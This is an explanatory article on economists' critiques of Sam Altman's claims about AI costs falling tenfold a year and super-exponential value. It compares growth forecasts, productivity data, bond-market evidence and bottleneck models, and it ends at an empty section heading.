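# Economists' critiques of Sam Altman's claims about AI abundance and super-exponential value

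## What Altman claims about falling costs and rising value

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Since 2024 he has argued in essays, talks and interviews that artificial intelligence will make the world far richer. He says that a given level of AI gets about ten times cheaper every year, and that each further step in intelligence is worth much more to society than the step before. Economists have mostly given smaller estimates. Some forecast only a modest rise in productivity. Others expect large but slow gains, because firms take years to reorganise and because the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest. Another group accepts the gains and asks who would get them. Many of these economists are replying to the AI industry as a whole and never mention Altman.

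### The three essays

In *The Intelligence Age*, published on his personal site in September 2024, Altman wrote, "A defining characteristic of the Intelligence Age will be massive prosperity" (quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler). He argued briefly that intelligence supplies ideas and energy supplies the means to carry them out. With "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy", people could incrementally fix the climate, settle space and complete physics. Altman expected the gains in the "next couple of decades", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*. Superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might be only "a few thousand days" away, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Altman also said that computing power has to become cheaper. If it stays scarce,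 he warned, wars could break out over AI, and AI could become a tool for the rich, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*.

The first objections came from the press and named Altman. *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (Axios, 2024) complained that AI still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a great deal to build and run. Siegler was friendlier, but noted that timelines as vague as Altman's lower the risk of visibly under-delivering.

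In *Reflections*, from January 2025, Altman wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. He also wrote that superintelligence would later speed up science and increase abundance.

The closest thing to an economic theory came a month later, in *Three Observations* (February 2025):

1. A model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources are chiefly data and computing power, both for training the model and for running it afterwards.
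2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. "The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature."

"Super-exponential" here means that each equal step up in intelligence multiplies value by a larger factor than the last step did.

Altman qualified his claims more than the essay's reputation suggests. He wrote that the world "will not change all at once" and that people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. He expected uneven effects, with some industries changing very little. He thought many goods would eventually become far cheaper, but that the prices of luxury goods and inherently limited things such as land might rise even more dramatically. He did not think technology would bring equality by itself, and he worried about the balance of power between capital and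 labour.

Altman wrote that by 2035 anyone should be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025. This is close to what his second observation implies if the trend continues. If the cost of using AI falls tenfold every year for ten years, AI becomes ten billion times cheaper, and the world has a little over eight billion people. Altman does not show this derivation, and he may have arrived at the forecast another way.

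### How steep is super-exponential?

Altman supports the third observation more with an illustration than an argument. He asks readers to imagine a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks up to a couple of days long. The agent would need a lot of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things. He then asks them to imagine a thousand or a million such agents in every field of knowledge work.

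This claim contains a real economic idea. The use of a program that helps workers is limited by the number of workers, whereas a firm can run as many copies of a program that does the whole job as it can afford. Small improvements can turn the first kind of program into the second. If a job has 20 steps, a program that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish without an error about 12 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will do so about 82 percent of the time. That gain of nine points per step makes the program nearly seven times as useful, and perhaps more, because a program that fails seven times out of eight can't be left to work unsupervised.

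By the same arithmetic, gains on any one job eventually level off. Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent lifts the success rate for the whole job only from 82 to 98 percent. For value to keep accelerating, better models have to keep opening up new jobs that are worth more than the old ones. Altman's candidate is science, where he thinks faster progress may surpass every other effect of AI.

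Put the first and third observations together and it becomes clear how much the third one asks for. Let R stand for resources and I for intelligence, and take the first observation literally with base-10 logarithms, so that I = log₁₀ R. Ten times the resources then buys one more point of intelligence. Let V be the value to society. Here are three ways V might depend on I:

| Resources R | Intelligence I | V = 10^(I/2) | V = 10^I | V = 10^(I²) |
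|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 10⁴ |
| 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 1,000 | 10⁹ |
| 10,000 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 10¹⁶ |

Because each point of intelligence (I) costs ten times as much as the one before, value (V) can grow exponentially with intelligence without growing faster than spending. If V = 10^I, value rises in proportion to spending. If V = 10^(I/2), ten times the spending buys only about 3.2 times the value, so returns diminish and a sensible investor would eventually stop.

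Only the last column shows the pattern Altman's argument requires, with the first tenfold increase in resources multiplying value by a thousand and the next by a hundred thousand. He concludes from the third observation that there is "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". Taken with that conclusion, the observation implies increasing returns to spending, meaning that the more the world has already invested in AI, the more the next dollar brings back. Most economic models assume that returns to a single input diminish, at least past some point.

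Value can grow super-exponentially with intelligence and still lag behind spending for a long time. Take V = 10^(I²/10). Each point of intelligence multiplies value by more than the previous point did, as the definition requires. But going from R = 10 to R = 100 only doubles value, and value does not grow faster than spending until R passes 100,000. The return on further spending therefore depends a good deal on where the world now is on the curve, which Altman does not say.

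He gives no unit for value either, and no data. Value could mean company revenue, national income, or something broader such as health and free time. Intelligence is even harder to define because it has no natural scale. Relabeling I² as "intelligence" would turn the last column of the table into an ordinary exponential without changing anything in the world. The phrase "linearly increasing intelligence" gets its meaning from the first observation, which defines intelligence as the log of resources. Only the direct relation between resources and value could therefore be tested, and *Three Observations* contains no measurement of it.

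The second observation strengthens the case. If the same money buys ten times the effective resources each year, intelligence rises by a point a year even on a flat budget. This assumes that savings on existing models carry over to building better ones, but they may not. For example, engineers can make last year's model much cheaper to run by shrinking it, without making this year's model more intelligent.

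### Has AI become ten times cheaper every year?

The cost claim is the one that outsiders can check, and it holds up fairly well. Altman's own illustration of it does not.

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Altman writes that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At his rule of a tenfold fall per year, the price would have fallen about 18-fold (10^(15/12)) over those roughly 15 months. The fall he cites is more than eight times larger and amounts to about 55-fold per year.

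The claim also fits poorly with OpenAI's price lists. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o launched in May 2024 at $5 and $15, a sixfold and a fourfold drop. A cheaper version that August cost $2.50 and $10, making the drop twelvefold and sixfold. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024 at 15 cents and 60 cents, does match the claim, since it was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output. Altman probably had that model in mind. If so, the price fall is real, but whether it is a fall for "a given level of AI" depends on how well the small model replaces the original GPT-4 on a given task.

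Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are a better way to hold the level of performance fixed, because one can compare the cost of reaching a given score this year with the cost last year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, did this in 2025 and found that token prices may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Altman's tenfold figure is at the bottom of that range.

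The rate also depends on the test. Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* use the "cost of pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder competition problems of AIME 2024. Tenfold a year is a reasonable single figure for the fall in "the cost of AI", though any single figure is a simplification. Even the slowest of these estimates is faster than Moore's law, which Altman states as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year.

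At a BlackRock conference in March 2026, Altman cited a larger figure. He said that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4. He put the interval at about 16 months but said he might have the timeline a little wrong, according to the transcript in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. Taken at face value, that is a nearly 180-fold drop per year. This is within the range of the earlier estimates, but it describes a favourable case. If an early model could barely solve a problem, and only at great length, the saving will be huge once a later model solves it easily.

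Falling AI prices do not necessarily reduce customers' bills. In the same talk, Altman said he wanted intelligence to be "too cheap to meter", a phrase he borrowed from the energy industry while conceding that it "didn't quite work" there. He also expected customers to spend tens of millions of dollars, and someday billions, on a single valuable problem. Both can be true because older AI can become cheap while customers spend more on the newest systems.

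### Richer, with a lower GDP?

By 2026 Altman had begun to say that prosperity might not appear in the usual statistics. At the BlackRock event he suggested that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He repeated the idea on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z that aired on 6 December 2026. In the Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he predicts that AI will push prices down strongly and make society much richer. He says that GDP may fall, and may be a poor measure anyway, but that ordinary people's quality of life will rise a great deal. A news flash from 新浪财经 (2026) reports the remark in nearly the same words.

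Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. Nominal GDP uses current prices, and real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Economists who study technology usually look at productivity instead. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and it is the usual measure of technology's contribution to growth. Labour productivity can rise when TFP does not. For example, if a firm buys each worker a second machine of the same kind, output per hour may rise even though the technology has not improved. A boom in data centres can have the same effect.

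Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid for something and what they do pay. GDP largely misses it, and Altman has a point here. Suppose a town's lawyers write 1,000 letters a year at $100 each. Then AI cuts the price to $1, and people order 20,000 a year. Spending on letters, and with it their contribution to nominal GDP, falls from $100,000 to $20,000, even though the town gets twenty times as many letters. The people who would have bought the first 1,000 anyway save $99,000, which is a gain in consumer surplus. If they get their letters from a free chatbot instead, there is no sale, and the letters add nothing to GDP.

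It is much harder to explain a fall in a whole country's GDP this way. The townspeople still have the $80,000 they used to spend on letters, and will probably spend it on something else. Real GDP should rise if statisticians measure the fall in price and the lawyers find other work. Real GDP could fall while life improves, but only if the statistics missed most of the gains or people stopped buying much of what they value and got it outside the market instead. A forecast of prosperity that is compatible with falling GDP therefore needs another measure, such as life expectancy, hours of work or the quantity of goods people consume, and Altman has not proposed one.

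The deflation remark is also hard to reconcile with the third observation. Investors get their money back from revenue, and consumer surplus is the part of the value that nobody pays for. If AI drives prices down as much as Altman expects, its value to society could rise super-exponentially while the income of AI companies did not, and exponentially growing investment would then have a reason to stop. In *Three Observations*, Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people hardly think about transistor companies. Competition also pushes down AI companies' income. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, which suggests that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with any fixed level of capability. It would have to keep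 building better models, but in the December interview Altman argued for a shared cap on how far models may exceed human intelligence, because he was not confident that people would otherwise stay in control.

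## Economists who expect modest growth, and how the forecasts compare

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024) puts the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The paper questions forecasts such as Goldman Sachs's, in which AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. It does not respond to Altman, whose three essays all appeared after its first draft of April 2024.

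### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu uses a task-based model, which treats the economy as a set of tasks and adds up the cost savings on those AI can do. A result called Hulten's theorem makes the adding up simple as long as the changes are small. The gain in TFP equals the affected tasks' share of the economy times the average cost saving on them. If AI cuts costs by a fifth on tasks worth 10 percent of GDP, TFP rises by 2 percent. Acemoglu fills in the formula as follows:

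1. AI can affect about 20 percent of US labour tasks, weighted by wages. This comes from ratings of what GPT-4 and related software could do.
2. Firms can profitably use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. For the rest, the costs exceed the benefits. This number comes from a study of computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on those tasks, the average from two 2023 studies of people working with AI.
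4. Labour makes up a little over half of the costs in the industries concerned, so the saving on total costs is 14.4 percent.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by the 14.4 percent cost saving gives 0.66 percent. The April 2024 draft had 0.71 percent, which implies a cost saving nearer 15 percent. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the abstract with that earlier figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

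Acemoglu then lowers the estimate because the early studies looked at tasks that are easy to learn, since success is easy to recognise. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. He supposes that at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves a quarter as much on the hard ones, which cuts the TFP gain to 0.53 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative. GDP could rise by more than TFP, about 0.9 to 1.6 percent over the decade, because firms would also invest more. But the extra investment comes out of consumption, so he does not count it as a welfare gain.

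Acemoglu's forecast has hardly changed since. In June 2026 he expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55 percent over ten years and to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks, as Lichtenberg reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026). In that interview he complained that people are "blindly taken in" by what OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others offer, but he did not name Altman. In a July essay, which Huxiu translated as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he repeated that the gains have yet to appear in productivity statistics.

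Acemoglu acknowledges that AI models have improved. In August he praised their mathematical proofs and said that only someone with their head in the sand could still call AI a "stochastic parrot", according to Lichtenberg's *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026). But he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. He also accepts that automation could bring huge productivity gains if AI came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, but he doubts that it is close. Much of his disagreement with the AI industry is therefore about the technology rather than economics.

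### What the calculation leaves out

The main objection to Acemoglu's method is that it misses the largest possible gains. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that his paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but omits the most important ones, above all faster research. Acemoglu addresses science in one sentence, excluding it because large-scale advances of that kind seem unlikely within ten years. He discusses new products and new kinds of work but leaves them out of his headline estimate.

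The omission matters because a cost saving raises productivity once, whereas faster invention can raise it every year. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to annual growth through research, the total gain would pass Acemoglu's 0.66 percent in seven years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* suggests that research that relies more on computing could double productivity growth.

Events in 2026 have strengthened this objection. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, less than two years after the journal published Acemoglu's paper. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites this as an example of AI speeding up research. But a proof adds nothing to TFP until someone turns it into a better product or method, and other sciences need laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic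 Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Alex Imas and co-authors have sketched scenarios that range from doubled output in some fields to a 15-fold increase in computer science and statistics, the latter if AI takes over the non-physical work.

Acemoglu's inputs are also dated. The 20 percent reflects what researchers thought AI could do in the GPT-4 era, and Carollo and colleagues note that newer models complete increasingly long software tasks. The 23 percent depends on costs, which have fallen quickly since. Acemoglu recalculated his estimate with cheaper chips, and separately with the larger savings seen in a study of programmers, and still got only about 0.9 percent. Better models are weaker evidence about how many firms will reorganise their work around AI, and his case is now strongest on that point.

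Suppose, more optimistically, that AI could affect 60 percent of tasks, firms adopted it for all of them, and it halved the labour cost of each. With labour at 53 percent of costs, the formula gives a gain of 16 percent over ten years, or about 1.5 points a year. That is more than 20 times Acemoglu's estimate and about the same as Goldman Sachs's forecast, but far below *explosive growth*, meaning growth at least ten times faster than today's, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. Hulten's theorem also becomes less reliable as the changes get larger, so the formula is least reliable in the cases Altman has in mind.

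### Other inputs, other forecasts

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Their estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's because they read the evidence on each input differently. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also starts from Acemoglu's framework, but assumes twice the exposure to AI and larger cost savings.

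Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 forecasts from banks, international bodies, academics and Epoch AI. Ten of them have AI adding 1.5 points a year or less. Eight of the 14 show the range:

| Forecast | Effect on annual growth | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points | AI profitably does 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | +0.15 points | 40% of GDP exposed; labour savings rise from 25% to 40% |
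| OECD, 2024 | +0.25 to 0.6 points | 30% cost savings; gains spread between industries |
| Aghion and Bunel | +0.68 to 1.3 points | Same formula as Acemoglu, or comparison with electricity and computers |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points | Widespread adoption; AI replaces up to a quarter of current work |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | +2.8 points | Knowledge workers 30% more productive; faster innovation |
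| Korinek and Suh | About 18% in total | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | About 30% in total | Enormous investment in computing; rapid automation |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since some measure TFP and others labour productivity or GDP. They are not all independent either. The Bank for International Settlements, which Cunningham lists at 2.5 points, assumed a productivity boost of 1.5 points based on earlier forecasts, including Goldman Sachs's, and then calculated the effects.

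Anton Korinek, an economist, helped write both the 2.8-point forecast and the 18 percent one, so the list does not simply set economists against AI insiders. The two forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about what AI can do. Among the insiders, Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, said that he did not personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States within ten years. Altman is not on the list because he has not given a growth rate.

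### What economists expect if AI does get that good

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the question of how capable AI will become from the question of what capable AI would do to the economy. They quote Altman as one of the people whose predictions prompted the survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the experts were paid $100 an hour.

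The respondents first gave their overall forecasts, then gave new ones assuming each of three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate case, it can do almost all of the programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid case, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

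Economists gave the rapid case a 14 percent chance on average, the moderate case 47 percent and the slow case 39 percent. The median forecasts for annual US GDP growth, averaged over the five years to each date, were:

| Group | Overall, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | If rapid, 2030 | If rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
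| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The 2050 column is the better test, because the rapid case would not be complete until most of the five years before 2030 had passed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 with annual growth of 3.5 percent than with 2.5 percent. But even the AI experts' median forecast is far below explosive growth. The economists' reasons for expecting modest growth included slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

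Karger and colleagues also measured where the disagreement comes from. For long-run outcomes, they found that most of the variation among experts came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued instead that forecasters mostly disagree about whether such AI will arrive. The finding suggests that better models alone will not settle the argument. However, the phrase "most tasks" leaves open which tasks remain, and two people who imagine different remaining tasks will give different growth rates. Karger and colleagues count that as a disagreement about economics, when it may partly be one about AI.

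The sample also has limits. Only two of the 69 economists came from the survey's pool of well-known economists, and participants were younger and less cited than those invited. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference. The survey also closed before the Navier–Stokes proof, so respondents might now put the odds of rapid progress higher.

### Productivity so far

US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a rise of 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter. CME Group puts growth at 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025.

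These numbers can't confirm or refute Acemoglu's forecast, because an effect of 0.07 points a year would be undetectable in a series that moved by a full point between 2023 and 2024. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, a change about three times as large as his yearly effect. But a boost of 1.5 points should become visible within a few years of starting.

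Carollo and colleagues think AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, though they expect AI to have large effects eventually. Other Federal Reserve researchers attribute much of the improvement to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour, as International Business Times reported in *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). Both can raise output per hour without any improvement in technology.

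Industry data provide weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but that adoption explained little of the aggregate change and a few industries accounted for most of the gains. Syverson (2026) found a similar pattern across sectors but could not clearly rule out chance. Even a firm correlation would not show whether AI made these industries more productive or whether productive industries adopted AI sooner.

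Studies of workers come closer to showing cause and effect, but the best-known recent ones measure jobs, not how much more a firm produces with AI. Karger and colleagues describe two from 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that after generative AI spread, US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to other workers. Comparing occupations does not show that AI caused the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard, who had Danish data on which firms had adopted AI, found similar declines among young workers, but these had little to do with whether the employer used AI. AI may therefore be only part of the reason for the declines.

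### A test in the bond market

Investors have reacted strongly to AI, but productivity figures have changed much less, as the Federal Reserve (2026) pointed out in July. In October 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi used market prices to test claims of "radical abundance" in a commentary that named Altman and ran in The Japan Times and Addis Fortune.

They looked at government bonds because high share prices may only mean that a few companies will make large profits. People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. In the simplest model, the real interest rate equals a constant for impatience plus γ times expected growth in consumption, where γ measures aversion to risk. If γ is 2, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. Expecting a world where everything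 is plentiful should push rates up too, since savings would no longer matter much.

Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US Treasury bonds instead typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Disappointment with the models probably does not explain the drop, because forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus generally came to expect faster AI progress around those dates. The economists concluded that bond investors were unconvinced that AI would bring broad or lasting growth.

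That conclusion now looks less secure. In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi revised the research behind the commentary as *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which covers 30 releases up to December 2025. Yields still fell, mostly around releases that brought the Metaculus forecasts forward. In the simple model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. But Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations under which investors expect *more* growth. AI might shift wealth towards people who own shares, while the households that buy safe bonds expect to consume less. Wealthy savers might put their AI gains into bonds. Or faster growth might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

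The data don't show which of these is right. Bond investors take AI seriously, but their behavior neither refutes Altman's prediction of abundance nor clearly supports it.

### How much could GDP miss?

Most of these forecasts could not test Altman's suggestion that GDP could fall while life improves. Of the 14 in Cunningham's list, 13 do not discuss consumer surplus. Some respondents in the survey who expected the fastest growth similarly said that GDP might stop being a useful measure in a radically changed world. The US national accounts also have no line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates its effects indirectly. The paper's baseline model finds that AI raises productivity.

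GDP can also make AI look better than it is, because building a data centre counts towards GDP even if no one ever benefits from it. GDP grew at a 3.4 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026, with investment in computers and related equipment up 37.4 percent, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

Acemoglu uses research on social media to illustrate how AI could raise GDP while making people worse off. Users would pay for Instagram or TikTok while everyone else is on it, but many would prefer that nobody used it. By his reading, such services can add $53 a month per user to revenue while reducing welfare by the equivalent of $19. If AI raised GDP by 2 percent through products like these, welfare would fall by 0.72 percent. He stresses that the numbers are very speculative.

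The error still has limits. If living standards grew by 3 percent a year while measured GDP grew by 2.5 percent, the missing gains after ten years would equal 5 percent of GDP, and the unmeasured benefits of free software could plausibly be that large. If living standards instead grew by 10 percent a year, they would be 2.6 times as high after a decade, while measured GDP would be only 1.3 times as high. The missing gains would then exceed all of measured GDP. GDP is therefore a poor guide to whether Acemoglu or Goldman Sachs is closer to the truth, but abundance on the scale Altman describes would be very hard to overlook.

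## Economists who expect large gains, but slowly

Other economists accept most of the AI industry's claims about the technology. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and some think machines will eventually do nearly every job. But they doubt that each step up in intelligence must be worth more than the last, because AI has to work alongside things that are not getting much cheaper, such as land, buildings and people's time.

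### How a bottleneck works

A *bottleneck* is a scarce input or slow task that limits total output however cheap or plentiful the others become. Growth economists also call it a weak link. Suppose an economy needs intelligence, I, and physical capacity, P, and its output is 2/(1/I + 1/P). Physical capacity stays at 1 while intelligence grows:

| Intelligence I | Output | Share of income spent on intelligence |
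|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.1% |

The first tenfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by 1.82, the next by 1.09 and the third by 1.01. Altman's third observation requires these multiples to rise. Unless physical capacity also grows, output never passes 2, however much intelligence the economy has. With intelligence at 100, doubling physical capacity nearly doubles output, to 3.92.

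The same logic explains why cheap intelligence need not make housing cheap. Say a new house costs $400,000, of which $50,000 pays for design, legal work, permits and sales. If AI did all of that for free, the house would still cost $350,000. The price might not fall even that far, because buyers who save money elsewhere can bid up the price of land.

Care is even harder to automate. AI can plan the shifts in a care home and write up the notes, but someone has to help the residents wash and dress. If AI raises wages in other jobs, the home has to pay more to keep its staff, so care can become more expensive while AI becomes cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

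One of OpenAI's own bottlenecks is the skilled construction labour it needs for its data centres. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026, when Altman said he wanted to "flood the world with intelligence", the company was working with North American building trades unions to bring more skilled workers into construction.

### Intelligence saturation

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings working paper (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), builds a full model on this idea. Kording comes from AI research and Marinescu from economics. They divide the economy into intelligence tasks, which people can do remotely, and physical tasks, which need a person or machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they require thought. In their model, AI can fully replace people at intelligence tasks but has a much harder time replacing them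 at physical ones.

The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. When it is below 1, the economy needs both inputs, and a glut of one can't make up for a lack of the other. The elasticity in the example above is 0.5. Kording and Marinescu use an estimate of how easily manufacturers swap workers for machines, which is also below 1. More AI then adds less and less to output if everything else stays fixed, which they call "intelligence saturation". When they assume an elasticity above 1 instead, output keeps rising with AI even if physical production never grows.

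The borrowed estimate is the weakest part of the argument, because how easily a factory replaces workers with machines is only indirect evidence of how easily a video call replaces a visit to the doctor. Kording and Marinescu have some more direct evidence from the pandemic, when American school districts that taught remotely had significantly worse results. This suggests that good teaching materials are a poor substitute for a classroom, but the remote teaching of 2020 may be a poor guide to what AI tutors can do.

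Kording and Marinescu call many of their other numbers illustrative and want to shift the debate from outcomes to measurable quantities. They reply to "tech experts" as a group and cite the futurist Ray Kurzweil, not Altman, for the idea of a singularity.

### Two futures from Jones and Tonetti

The most detailed bottleneck model comes from two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They begin with an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of σ, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Here is what that means for software, and for all cognitive work:

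| Elasticity σ | Infinite software (2% of GDP) | Infinite cognitive labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so they expect surprisingly little gain even from infinite cognitive labour. The table also shows how much their result depends on that choice.

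These are one-off gains. To see how growth might change over time, Jones and Tonetti first measure past automation. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth since then. Better machines would therefore have achieved little if firms had not also kept moving more tasks to them.

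But the estimates are sensitive to the assumed pace of automation. If ChatGPT overstated that pace by a factor of two, the 3.6-point gap could be as small as 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward. New ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, including research, and the extra output pays for more research. They try two speeds:

- **AI continues the historical pattern.** Machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant.
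- **AI breaks with the past.** Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Infinite income means that growth speeds up until the model no longer describes anything real; it is not a literal forecast. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides from May 2026, Jones (2026) gave higher figures for the fast case, 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, and concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly". Jones quotes Dario Amodei, head of the rival AI company Anthropic, and does not mention Altman.

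Even the fast case's timing may be too early, because its simulated economy grows by more than 4 percent a year from the start, around 2020. The United States has not sustained that rate in the 2020s.

If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes at either speed. But if 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. At the slower speed, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years.

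In a middle case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti use this case to work out when an economy has increasing returns, which Altman needs for his claim that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. Let Φ (phi) be the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth leads to a bigger one, and growth explodes. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

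Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, a value of 0.95 leads to growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. A value of 0.90 would lead to 9 percent, and a value of 1 would lead to explosive growth. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely, so the model supports slow acceleration over the next few decades much better than it supports any particular long-run future.

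### Could AI remove the bottlenecks?

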